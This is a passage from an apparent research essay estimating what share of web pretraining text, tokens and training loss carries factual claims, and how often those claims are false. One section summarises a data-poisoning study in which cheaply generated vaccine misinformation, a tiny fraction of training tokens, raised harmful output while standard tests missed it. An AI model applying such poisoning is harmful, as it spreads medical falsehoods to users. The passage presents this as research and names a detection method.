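The two registers that mostly state facts, narrative and informational description, add up to 45.7% in one column and 45.2% in the other. The totals match partly by luck, since each register's share differs so much between the columns, but they suggest that a little under half of web pages mainly report events or describe things. Fiction hardly affects the narrative figure, because short stories and novels made up only 149 of the 15,171 narrative pages in the 2012 sample. News and sports reports made up more than two thirds.

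The columns differ most on selling, which raters found very hard to recognize. In the 2012 sample, exactly one rater chose informational persuasion for 4,506 pages, and all four chose it for only 216. The other raters often saw plain description or opinion. The 1.6% is therefore likely to be too low, and some of the pages that raters labeled description were probably advertisements. The sample also left out pages with fewer than 75 words, which would exclude many short advertisements.

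*HPLT 3.0* (2025), a report on the successor to HPLT v2, finds that narrative is usually the most common register across languages, though selling and other persuasion are often at least as common in the larger European languages. It also reports that news and sales descriptions replaced blogs and encyclopedia articles as the most common narrower categories, probably because the new version removed duplicates across the whole collection instead of within each crawl.

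Opinion makes up a larger share of the web when measured in words instead of pages. In the released version of the 2012 corpus, news reports are 21% of pages but 16% of words, while opinion blogs are 13% of pages and 18% of words. The average opinion blog is about 1,600 words long, nearly twice the length of the average news report. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives approximate token counts for a less heavily cleaned version of HPLT v2: 695 billion for informational description, 545 billion for narrative, 421 billion for informational persuasion, 416 billion for opinion, 314 billion for discussion and 100 billion for how-to text. Opinion has about three quarters as many tokens as narrative here, compared with less than a third in the table above. Differences in cleaning and in the handling of pages with several labels may explain part of the gap, but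 the length of opinion pieces probably explains some of it too. Models train on tokens, so page counts overstate how factual their training text is.

### Where people disagree

All four raters agreed on the register of 37% of the pages in the 2012 sample, and three of the four agreed on another 32%. The overall kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. It was 0.86 for discussions, which are easy to recognize, and 0.51 for narrative. It was only 0.37 for informational description and 0.36 for opinion, the two registers that are most important to distinguish here.

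Biber and colleagues argue that many of the split votes reflect real mixtures. Only seven of the 28 possible pairs of the eight registers were common among pages where raters divided two against two. They argue that confusion should have scattered the splits more widely. This isn't entirely convincing, because confused raters would also split mostly between the most common and most similar registers. But the paper's examples are clearly mixtures, such as a newspaper piece that recounts a cycling trip and describes the route.

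Some of this disagreement doesn't affect a count of factual claims. When two raters call a page narrative and two call it informational, it mostly states facts either way. The disagreement matters when one rater chose narrative or informational description and another chose opinion, persuasion, instruction or discussion. The common splits of this kind cover about 10,500 pages, or 22% of the sample. The true figure is higher, because this total leaves out pages where one rater disagreed with the other three. Ordinary readers therefore disagree on at least a fifth of web pages about whether the main purpose is to state facts.

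The automatic labels have the same problems. The HPLT classifier had an F1 score of 77% on the five languages it was trained on and 66% on eleven others. People can disagree even on simpler judgements. When Czech speakers checked samples of HPLT 3.0 for "unnatural" text, one flagged 34% of documents and another flagged 1%.

### From pages to sentences

A page that mainly states facts also contains sentences that don't, and an opinion blog contains some that do, so measuring how much text states facts requires labeling individual sentences. Some of the text isn't prose at all. In checks of HPLT 3.0, between 29% and 43% of English documents (a 95% confidence interval) contained leftovers such as navigation menus or cut-off text.

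ClaimBuster, a dataset for training automatic fact-checkers, contains 23,533 sentences from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. About 35% of the sentences make a factual claim, with 24% making one worth checking and 11% making one of little public interest. Candidates spend much of their time making promises and attacking each other, so the 35% figure should apply best to transcripts and political arguments in comment sections, and it is surely too low for encyclopedia articles.

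News is more factual, though less so than one might expect. Janyce Wiebe and colleagues found that about 44% of sentences in news articles were subjective, even after they had removed editorials and reviews. Some of these subjective sentences also state facts, because the definition covers the opinions of people in the story as well as the reporter's. For example, "The minister called the plan a disgrace" counts as subjective, but anyone with a recording could check whether the minister said it.

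Committed-belief annotation comes closest to what this count needs, because it marks what the writer presents as true. In a 2009 pilot study, Diab and colleagues labelled about 10,000 words from several genres. "The bridge opened in 1871" expresses a committed belief, "the bridge may have opened in 1871" expresses a weaker one, and "I hope the bridge opens soon" expresses only a wish. The method still needs a second test for whether a claim can be checked, since someone can be fully committed to the view that Canberra is dull. The pilot sample is also far too small to represent the web.

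*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) labeled three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of 3 trillion tokens. It looked for events, defined as things that happened at a particular time to someone or something, and excluded anything hypothetical, negated or still to come. Only 35% of the passages in an unweighted draw contained two or more events. This figure leaves out most timeless facts, such as which city is the capital of Australia, and includes invented events in fiction, so it can't stand in for the share of factual claims. It does show that most passages don't report events densely, even though narrative is a common register.

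Johnson and colleagues also rate each passage on a scale, rather than assigning it to a category, for qualities such as how firmly it places the reader in a time and place. On another common measure of agreement, where 1 is again perfect, their annotators averaged 0.75 for how passages portray characters and 0.69 for setting. These figures aren't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.47 for registers, but they suggest that people may find it easier to judge *how much* a short passage narrates than to pick one label for a whole page. The same might be true of factual claims.

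### A rough figure

We can turn the format shares into an estimate by guessing how much of the text in each group is in sentences that make factual claims. The percentages in the three right-hand columns below are guesses. The sentence studies constrain them only loosely. Debates suggest about a third for argumentative talk, and the news figures suggest well over half for reporting.

| What the text mostly does | Share of corpus | Low | Middle | High |
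|---|---|---|---|---|
| States facts | 28.5% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Mixes facts with opinion and talk | 37.6% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Sells, instructs, entertains, reviews or points elsewhere | 31.3% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Records data or program output | 2.7% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| **Whole corpus** | | **31%** | **50%** | **69%** |

Perhaps half of the text in a lightly filtered web corpus makes factual claims, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It is probably somewhat higher in a corpus like Blu-WERP, which has far more nonfiction and knowledge articles.

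Personal blogs account for 10 of the 38 percentage points between the low and high estimates, because they are common and vary widely in how much they state facts. They range from holiday accounts full of checkable claims to complaints about the government that may contain hardly any. Labelling 2,000 sentences, each from a different randomly chosen page, would give the share of factual sentences to within about two percentage points, apart from disagreements among the labellers.

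## How many tokens carry a fact

If about half of the text in a web corpus makes factual claims, the share of tokens that carry facts must be well below half, because most words in a factual sentence are grammar and phrasing. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". Only the date, the place and the mother's name require knowledge about Napoleon. Anyone who knows that people have mothers and are born somewhere at some time could supply the rest.

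Zhao and colleagues needed to separate the two because they were building a language model that keeps specific facts in a database and looks them up as it writes. Such a model can be small, and its developers can correct or delete a fact by editing the database. The published version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), calls it a limited-memory language model. To train one, developers have to mark the facts throughout the training corpus, which also produces a count of fact spans across billions of tokens.

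### How the facts get marked

Marking billions of tokens with a large model would cost too much, so both versions of the method start with a small sample. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. They used a second model to filter out bad marks, such as facts that the context did not support, then trained a fairly small Llama model on the rest and used it to mark the whole corpus. Each fact had to consist of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio. They left the looked-up values out of the pretraining loss, so the model is trained to recognize when to look up a birthplace in the database but not to memorize "Ajaccio".

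In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped the fixed form and let any phrase count as a fact. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the facts in 60,000 documents, a quarter from Wikipedia and the rest from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They gave it 512 tokens at a time because its marking got much worse as documents got longer. They then trained a small tagger to copy Gemini's marks by labelling every token as the beginning of a fact, the inside of one or neither. The tagger takes little enough compute to run on 90 billion tokens.

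One way to test whether the tagger finds the right tokens is to train a model without them and see what it fails to learn. Feldman and colleagues trained a lookup model and an ordinary model of the same size (360 million parameters) on the same web text. In completing factual statements, the ordinary model scored 50.5% and the lookup model scored 54.5%, or 33.3% with its database switched off. On tests of general language understanding, the two models scored 55.0% and 55.1%. So the marked tokens seem to hold much of the factual knowledge and little of the language ability. They don't hold all the factual knowledge, since the lookup model still completed a third of the statements without its database.

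### What counts as a fact

The instructions for Gemini define a fact as something that a person might type into a search engine. Gemini was to mark the narrowest phrase that makes sense on its own. For the place where a ceremony was held, that phrase is "Paris", but for a team's medal count it is "25 medals in total", because "25" would be ambiguous.

A reader must also be able to ask the question using only the text up to the end of that sentence. In "Cuyamaca Reservoir is located on Boulder Creek", each name could be the answer to a question about the other, so Gemini marks only "Boulder Creek". This suits next-token prediction because the reservoir's name is already in the context when the model predicts "Boulder Creek".

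Neither Gemini nor the tagger checks whether a statement is true. A page with the wrong year for the Battle of Gettysburg gets the same mark as a page with the right one, and the wrong year goes into the database. This is an advantage when counting fact tokens, because the definition includes false facts.

The exclusions are more of a problem. Gemini was told to skip anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as "Paris is the capital of France". By that rule, it might leave either "Canberra" or "Sydney" unmarked on a page about the capital of Australia. Many shared errors concern things people think they already know, so Gemini probably left a larger proportion of shared errors unmarked than of other claims.

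The marks also miss many claims whose truth depends on an ordinary word. "Reading in dim light damages your eyes" contains no date, name or quantity, and whether it is true depends on the verb. Such claims have no fact span under the strict definition, but information about whether they are true might still help a model predict them. The counts below therefore cover only specific facts, and general claims would add to them.

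### From spans to tokens

Feldman and colleagues' database has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, one for each marked span. They put that corpus at about 3 billion tokens, or one span for every 12 or 13 tokens. The spacing may be a little wider. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted 3.6 billion tokens in English Wikipedia with a different tokenizer, which would mean one span for every 15 tokens.

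Adding the 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu brings the database to about 2.2 billion entries, so the web pages contribute nearly 2 billion spans, or roughly one for every 46 tokens. Educational pages often explain things instead of listing particulars. One of the worked examples for Gemini, a passage about vector spaces, has only one marked phrase, "Functional Analysis", while the opening sentence of a painter's biography has five.

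FineWeb-Edu is not a random sample of the web either, because its pages were chosen by an automated quality rating from Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Less filtered corpora contain many news reports and product pages, which are full of names and figures. They also contain many personal blogs, and much of what those report is nothing a stranger would search for. The density in an ordinary web corpus could therefore be higher or lower than one in 46.

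The count also depends heavily on what the developers want to look up. Zhao and colleagues' first system extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, and Feldman and colleagues got about 145 million when they rebuilt it. Some of the increase came from reading whole articles, which the first system had cut off after 1,024 tokens. Allowing any phrase to count as a fact raised the total to 240 million.

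To check the tagger, Feldman and colleagues ran it on the first 512 or so tokens of 25 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. It marked 790 spans, about one for every 16 tokens, or more often if some of the articles were shorter than 512 tokens. Claude Opus 5 then judged every mark and searched for facts the tagger had missed, and the researchers examined several of the documents themselves. Of the marks, 89.1% picked out a real fact, meaning one worth looking up, that the tagger had not already marked. The tagger found 97.4% of the 723 facts, missing 19. Nobody checked whether the facts were true.

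On this evidence, the span counts for Wikipedia are about 9% too high, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Gemini itself marked only 620 spans in the same text, so two capable models disagree by more than 9% about what to mark. The check included no web pages, so the figure for FineWeb-Edu is less certain.

The published examples are a rough guide for converting spans into tokens. The page for the released tagger, lil-lab's *CoLMLM-Fact-Span-Annotator*, has the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes". The tagger marks "Warsaw", "1867" and "two Nobel Prizes", which is five of the 13 words. The three complete examples in Gemini's instructions contain 15 spans totalling 43 words. Together, these examples average a little under three words per span. Names and numbers often break into several tokens, so three to five tokens per span seems a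 reasonable guess.

| Text | Tokens per span | Fact tokens, at 3 per span | At 4 per span | At 5 per span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, from the size of the database | 12.5 | 24% | 32% | 40% |
| Wikipedia, from the quality check | 16 | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 46 | 7% | 9% | 11% |

Fact tokens make up perhaps a quarter of the tokens in Wikipedia, or somewhat more, and perhaps a little under a tenth in educational web text.

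Some fact tokens are easy to predict. After "two Nobel", the word "Prizes" is almost certain, as is "of Mexico" after "the Gulf". In most spans the first token or two determine what the fact is, so knowing the truth could substantially improve a model's predictions at only some of the fact tokens.

### A cross-check with named entities

Gottesman and colleagues also used Wikipedia, but marked every mention of an entity, such as a person, place or organization, to find exactly when each one appears during a model's training. They combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks with a program that matches names to entries in a database and another that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, this lets them tell "Buffalo" the team from "Buffalo" the city.

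They found about 400 million mentions in 3.6 billion tokens, or one for every nine. Mentions are denser than fact spans because they include pronouns and repeated names. The name-matching program alone found 203 million, or one for every 18 tokens, which is close to the density of fact spans.

The agreement shows only that the span count has the right order of magnitude, because two quite different sets of tokens can easily have similar sizes. In the sentence about Marie Curie, for example, her name is an entity but not a marked fact, and "1867" is a marked fact but not an entity.

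Feldman and colleagues told Gemini to aim for roughly the density of links in a well-edited encyclopedia article. Gottesman and colleagues' corpus has 115 million links, or one for every 31 tokens, so the tagger marks at least twice as many facts as it would at that density. Much of the difference is probably legitimate, because Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention of an entity in an article, and editors rarely link dates or quantities. Still, following the instruction literally would leave about half as many fact tokens in Wikipedia.

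### Facts that appear only a few times

Gottesman and colleagues also counted how many links point to each entity. About 4.3 million entities have at least one, and they divide up as follows:

| Links to the entity | Number of entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
| 2 to 10 | 2.2 million | 51% |
| 11 to 100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| More than 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

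Three quarters of these entities have ten links or fewer. Editors mostly link an entity once per article, so the number of links roughly indicates how many articles mention it. Individual facts about an entity must be rarer still. A minor footballer may appear in ten articles about matches and clubs, while only one of them gives his birthplace.

A model can't learn a rarely stated fact from repetition, as it can the capital of Australia. If only one article in the corpus gives a footballer's birthplace, the model has to predict it from related information, such as his surname, his first club and where that club's players usually come from. If that article is wrong, no other article in the corpus gives the correct birthplace.

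However, many rare facts will be impossible to infer because nothing else in the corpus bears on them. A model can infer only some, such as the bridge's opening year from the company's accounts, and these counts don't measure how many.

Experiments with small models are consistent with this. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on their marked Wikipedia and tested them on questions about its entities. Accuracy was 7.4% overall, but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is a poor guide to how many rare facts a current model can memorize. Frequency was also not the only influence, as the models learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that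 appeared more than 1,000 times.

A fact that is rare in Wikipedia might be common on the web, where thousands of sites copy from Wikipedia. The web also has many facts that Wikipedia lacks. When Feldman and colleagues tested their model on 895 held-out pages from FineWeb-Edu, a database built from Wikipedia alone helped little, but adding facts from other web pages improved the model's predictions a lot. Because the added facts came from different pages, this shows that the web often repeats or rephrases facts missing from Wikipedia. It doesn't show how many facts appear on only one page.

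### The share of the loss

Counting tokens gives every token equal weight, but training minimizes the loss, which is spread unevenly across tokens. Suppose a model that knows nothing about Marie Curie has just read her name in the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", and that each word is one token. The words "was", "born", "in" and "in" are easy to guess and might each have a loss of 1 bit. If a thousand birthplaces seem equally likely, the loss on "Warsaw" is 10 bits, and if fifty years seem equally likely, the loss on "1867" is 5.6 bits. These two fact tokens are a third of the tokens after her name but account for 80% of the loss on them.

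If a model has learned about Marie Curie and gives both answers a probability of 90%, each answer adds 0.15 bits, and together they make up only 7% of the loss. Fact tokens make up a larger share of the loss than of the tokens because most facts are too rare for a model to have learned in advance. As a model learns the common facts, a growing share of its remaining loss on fact tokens comes from the rare ones.

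The difference per token is probably smaller than in the first example. A full date such as "21 May 1925" adds about 14 bits to the loss of a model that hasn't learned it: 5 for the day, 3.6 for the month and 5.6 for the year. Spread over three tokens, that is nearly 5 bits each. But some tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so the same date takes seven tokens at 2 bits each, which may be no more than the loss on an ordinary token. Ordinary tokens can also have high loss, because a writer can continue a sentence in many ways, and few of those choices depend on what is true.

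Measuring how a model performs when it can look facts up gives some idea of the total. Researchers usually report the results as perplexity, which is two raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8, for example, means an average loss of 3 bits, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Feldman and colleagues tested their Wikipedia-trained models on 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a version written in basic English. The articles were not in the training data, but most of their facts probably were.

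| Model size | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity with lookup | Difference in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 14.4 | 11.8 | 0.29 bits per token |
| 360 million parameters | 14.0 | 10.5 | 0.42 bits per token |

For the larger model, the difference is about 11% of the ordinary model's loss. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gain with their earlier system, which lowered perplexity by 1.98 points on average.

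That 11% isn't the fact tokens' share of the loss, because the averages for the lookup model leave out the fact tokens between the markers, which would be the hardest to predict without a database. In Feldman and colleagues' sample outputs, the model often repeats the fact just after the closing marker, but by then it only has to copy it. The difference also includes any help the looked-up facts give in predicting the words around them.

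The opening marker also makes prediction easier, because it signals that a fact comes next. Feldman and colleagues therefore calculated a more pessimistic perplexity that includes the loss from predicting the marker, and the lookup models still performed better. It is fairly safe to conclude that supplying facts makes text easier to predict, but this result doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's loss falls on the facts themselves.

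The share of loss that falls inside the marked spans would be simple to measure directly, by running an ordinary model on the corpus and adding up its loss inside and outside them. Without that measurement, any estimate of the share depends on a guess about how much higher the loss is on a fact token than on any other token.

| Cost of a fact token relative to other tokens | Share of the loss in FineWeb-Edu (9% fact tokens) | Share of the loss in Wikipedia (25% fact tokens) |
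|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13% | 33% |
| 2 times | 17% | 40% |
| 3 times | 23% | 50% |

A ratio between 1.5 and 3 seems plausible, given that the later tokens in a span tend to be easy to predict. In educational web text, fact tokens would then account for between an eighth and a quarter of the loss. On well-known subjects, the ratio should be lower for a large model than for a small one, because the large model has already memorized the answers. The two models' ratios should be closer on facts that the corpus states only once.

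## How reliable the sources and claims in training corpora are

Estimating how many fact tokens are false requires both a count of fact tokens and the claim error rate, the share of factual claims in a body of text that are false. At a rate of 1%, disagreement tokens would be rare even in a text as full of facts as an encyclopedia. At 20%, they would be common, and training would heavily penalize a model that was always confident in the truth.

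The direct way to measure a corpus's error rate is to draw claims at random and check each one. This is slow, because checking a minor footballer's birthplace can mean searching through old newspapers. Most audits have therefore measured something easier to check, such as the reputation of the website a page came from or the apparent quality of the page. These audits cover far more text, but their results don't directly give an error rate.

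### Ratings of websites

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) mainly looked for toxic language in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the corpus OpenAI used for GPT-2, but they also made an early check of its sources' reliability by comparing web addresses with published ratings of news sites. They traced at least 272,000 documents, about 12% of those they compared, to news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability.

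Two later audits examined C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted where its text came from and found surprisingly large amounts from patents and US military websites. They did not measure accuracy. In 2023 the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI ranked C4's roughly 15 million websites by size and looked up news outlets in NewsGuard's trustworthiness ratings. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, ranked 65th by size and the American site Breitbart 159th, and both had low trustworthiness scores.

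No single site supplies much of C4. Google's patent site ranked first with about 0.5% of the tokens, and Wikipedia second with about 0.2%, so a site ranked 65th must have supplied less than 0.2%.

In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to extend ratings to the whole web. They mapped the links between domains in Common Crawl for the last three months of 2024, covering 45 to 51 million domains a month. Expert scores exist for only 11,520 domains, or about one for every 4,000 mapped. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings from six groups that judge different things, including reliability, bias and transparency.

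To fill the gap, Kondrup and colleagues trained models to predict a domain's score from its text and its links. The best model was off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.167 for a rule that gives every domain the average score. But the test used only domains that experts had chosen to rate, most of them news sites, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on other sites, such as personal blogs.

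The same project has a much larger set of yes-or-no labels, covering 662,575 domains. Nearly all of them come from lists of phishing sites, which imitate banks and shops to steal passwords, and lists of legitimate sites for comparison. Fewer than 5,000 come from lists about misinformation. The labels divide almost evenly between credible and not credible, but this reflects which lists the researchers combined, not the state of the web. The phishing and misinformation labels also measure different things. A model trained only on the misinformation labels classified about 47% of all the test domains correctly, while giving every domain the same answer would have been correct for about 53%.

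Some published reliability labels depend on how a site ranks against other sites. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024) uses the same 11,520 expert scores and labels the bottom 40% of sites unreliable. It would label 40% unreliable even if every site checked its facts perfectly.

### Why a rating is not an error rate

A site with a terrible reputation still gets most names and dates right. Even a propaganda outlet that misleads readers about what a meeting meant has to report who met whom, and where. Good newspapers also make mistakes, and training corpora may contain much more of their text.

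An audit of site ratings can't determine how many of a corpus's claims are false. Suppose an audit finds that 12% of a corpus comes from poorly rated sites. If 5% of claims from those sites and 1% of claims from well-rated sites are false, then 1.5% of all claims are false, and well-rated sites account for 59% of them. If the two rates are 20% and 2% instead, the overall rate is 4.2%, and poorly rated sites account for most of the false claims.

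Most of the corpus also has no rating, because ratings mainly cover news. Personal blogs make up more of WebOrganizer's corpus than news does, and hardly any of them have a rating.

### How easily false text gets in

Another way to judge a source is by who can publish in it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched The Pile, an open training corpus, for mentions of 60 medical concepts. About 27% of the mentions were in parts of the corpus, such as its Common Crawl pages, where anyone can publish without an editor or moderator. The rest were in parts with more oversight, such as collections of biomedical papers. The 27% figure measures how exposed the corpus is to false medical claims, and the share of mentions that are wrong could be far lower.

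Alber and colleagues then tested what an attacker could do with this exposure. They had a chatbot write articles full of medical misinformation, replaced some ordinary training text with them, and trained new models on the result. In one test they used 2,000 articles about vaccines, which made up about 0.001% of the training tokens and cost about $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the models' output with a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful passages.

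An error rate of 1% would be a thousand times the share of planted text in the vaccine test, but this comparison exaggerates the danger of ordinary web errors. The planted articles were all wrong in the same direction on one subject, an extreme case of shared error. The same number of false tokens spread over footballers' birthplaces and the opening years of bridges would give a model nothing consistent to learn.

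### Grades for whole documents

The largest attempt to grade documents is by the company Essential AI. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, which is what remained of 248.4 billion Common Crawl documents after the developers removed duplicates, other languages and poor-quality text. Every document has labels in twelve categories, including one for technical correctness. The grades are as follows:

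| Grade | What the document shows |
|---|---|
| Technically flawed | Significant errors that undermine its content |
| Partially correct | Some correctness, with flaws, omissions or mistakes in calculation or terminology |
| Mostly correct | Minor flaws, omissions or incomplete explanations |
| Highly correct | Precise definitions, clear explanations and almost no errors |
| Exceptionally correct | Formal proofs, precise calculations and no flaws |

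The dataset's documentation, *Essential-Web*, lists two further codes, one for documents with no technical content or too little context and one for documents the model can't classify. Many holiday blogs and shop pages presumably belong under the first code, however many false claims they contain.

The scale grades truth and thoroughness together. A page can lose a grade for leaving something out, even if everything on it is true, and an accurate news report can't reach the top grade because it has no proofs or calculations. A count of pages in the lowest two grades would therefore include both false pages and sloppy ones.

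The method used to produce the grades is a bigger problem. A model with 32 billion parameters labeled 104.6 million documents, and Essential AI trained a model with half a billion parameters to reproduce those labels, then ran it on the whole corpus. The small model's only input is the document itself. It may detect a botched equation, but it cannot check whether a bridge opened in 1871 or 1873. For most specific facts, its grades can only reflect whether the page looks like the work of an accurate writer.

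The agreement figures don't show how good the grades are. On randomly chosen pages, the small model's correctness grades agreed with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a kappa of 0.72. The kappa for its teacher was only 0.52, which is odd because the small model learned the task from it. Lenient scoring may be part of the reason, since each model could give a document two grades and any overlap counted as agreement. On science pages, chance alone would have produced agreement 78% of the time for the small model and 55% for the teacher.

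Essential AI also had six people label 1,150 documents for subject, page type, depth of reasoning and education level, but not for correctness. They often disagreed, with kappas between pairs of people ranging from 0.38 to 0.54. Correctness seems at least as hard to judge as these labels.

The grades are public, so anyone can count them. About 116 million documents have a label for mathematics, and 19.8 million passed one of the developers' filters, which required mathematics as the main subject, one of the top two correctness grades, a suitable page type and some reasoning. At least 17% of the mathematics pages therefore have one of the top two grades. The rest could also have those grades but have failed another requirement, so we can't infer much from this about how many pages are flawed.

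### From documents to claims

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) checked more directly for false statements. It used a language model to sort 10,000 documents from each of several sources into those with a factual error, those without one, and those where factuality is undefined, such as poems. The last group keeps pages that make no claims from being counted as accurate.

A page with one mistake gets the same label as a page with fifty. If every page makes 40 claims and 1% of claims are false, independently of one another, then 33% of pages contain at least one error. A third of web pages could therefore be labeled "inaccurate" even if only 1% of their claims were false.

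*AutoData* (2026), a study of how to select pretraining text, uses the model Gemini 3 Flash to list each false claim in a document, quote it and explain what is wrong. The instructions limit the list to things like dates, numbers, names, events and attributions, which is close to the definition of a fact span. Anyone who also counted the claims not on the list could calculate an error rate.

However, that rate would be too low, because the instructions tell the model to list only errors it is confident about and to treat false alarms as worse than misses. The model also has to rely on general knowledge, so it should detect the error if a text says Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it cannot detect a wrong year for an obscure bridge. A checker like this is better at finding errors that contradict what most people say than errors in rare facts, where the truth could help a model most.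 It could also mark a true claim as false if most people are wrong about it.

### Errors that someone has already corrected

An auditor can use corrections published by official bodies instead of relying on a model's memory. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) took corrections to EU laws, verified errata to Internet standards (the technical rules that let computers exchange data) and retractions of scientific papers, then searched open training datasets for the uncorrected versions.

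In EurlexResources, a dataset for training models on EU law, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that the search could test (95.5%) were still in their original form. The dataset holds the laws as first published, and Gracia found no correction notices in the files checked.

Some of the errors have also spread to ordinary websites. At least 124 of 1,764 errors in EU laws appeared in the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, and 113 of them were on sites outside the EU's own. A sample of FineWeb contained at least 60 of 2,321 errors in Internet standards. One of these standards gives 51 instead of 53 as the number that identifies a network setting. The count of 60 covers pages that a crawler saved more than a month after someone reported the error. If the month is measured from the erratum's last update instead, only two errors remain, mostly because a change of system in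 2019 updated many errata at once.

Gracia also estimated that peS2o, a corpus of academic papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus.

These figures measure how often known errors remain in the text, and they are weak evidence of how common errors are. The 95.5% is a share of known errors, and most sentences in EU law never needed a correction. Of the tens of millions of papers in peS2o, fewer than one in a thousand is a known retraction. Even a retracted paper may be mostly true. The notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers, and many of the others concern plagiarism, duplicate publication or faked peer review.

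A single AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying, and several of the study's planned checks failed, so the exact counts are uncertain. The main result for EU law is still hard to doubt, because a dataset that omits the corrections still contains the errors.

### Claims checked against other evidence

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani and colleagues (2025) sampled facts from English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradicted them. People then reviewed what the system found. At least 3.3% of the sampled facts contradicted another fact in Wikipedia.

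When two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If the sampled statement is the wrong one half the time, contradictions alone imply that about 1.7% of Wikipedia's facts are false. The true figure should be higher, because this method can't find an error in a fact that Wikipedia states only once. Gottesman and colleagues' link counts suggest that such facts are probably common.

In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica without saying which was which. Jim Giles reported in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* that, across 42 pairs, the experts found 162 problems in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Britannica disputed the findings. The totals include omissions and misleading statements, so the number of plainly false claims was lower. Wikipedia has also changed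 a great deal since then.

The usual way to measure a newspaper's accuracy is to send its stories to the people they mention and ask what is wrong with them. Scott Maier did this with 14 American newspapers in *Accuracy Matters* (2005), and the people surveyed found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. They could object to exaggeration or missing context as well as wrong facts, but they may have missed errors that weren't about themselves.

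A story makes many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can put at least one error in 61% of stories. If errors are independent, that rate would be 4.6% for stories with 20 claims each, or 1.9% for stories with 50. Errors probably cluster in careless stories, in which case the true rate per claim would be somewhat higher.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) gives newer figures for a narrow kind of text, the comments that human and AI reviewers write about scientific papers. These comments are easier to check than most claims because the paper usually shows whether a comment describes it correctly. Factual errors occurred in 4.8% of comments on language processing papers and 2.5% of comments on natural science papers. The median comment was 17 words in the first group and 70 in the second, so the difference in error rates is probably even larger per claim than per comment. Unlike most people who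 write on the web, reviewers are experts with the paper in front of them.

Databases of fact-checks are large, but they can't provide an error rate for training text. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on 236,954 records from organizations such as PolitiFact and Snopes, and fact-checkers rated more than 75% of the claims false or misleading. However, fact-checkers choose claims that seem risky and newsworthy, and rarely check routine ones such as a shop's opening hours.

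### False, imprecise and uncheckable

All these figures depend on what counts as an error. Gracia drew 100 of the uncorrected errors in EU law at random and had an AI model classify them. Twenty changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference or the responsible authority. In one of the study's examples, the French version of a directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. Another 26 changed the scope of a rule, the category that Gracia considers most open to debate. The remaining 54 changed none of these. The same sample could therefore contain 20, 46 or 100 errors, depending on how strict the checker is.

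Some cases are hard to classify even when the categories are clear. The Italian version of a directive on company reporting referred to companies with an average of 500 employees instead of more than 500. Taken literally, the wording covers only companies with an average of exactly 500, but many readers would guess the intended meaning.

Many errors of this sort are also slips. Whoever wrote 51 for the network setting may well have known that it was 53. If so, the claim is false but the author's belief was true, so the token is not a disagreement token. The same goes for lies, such as the falsified or fabricated data that retraction notices cite for 7% of the matched papers.

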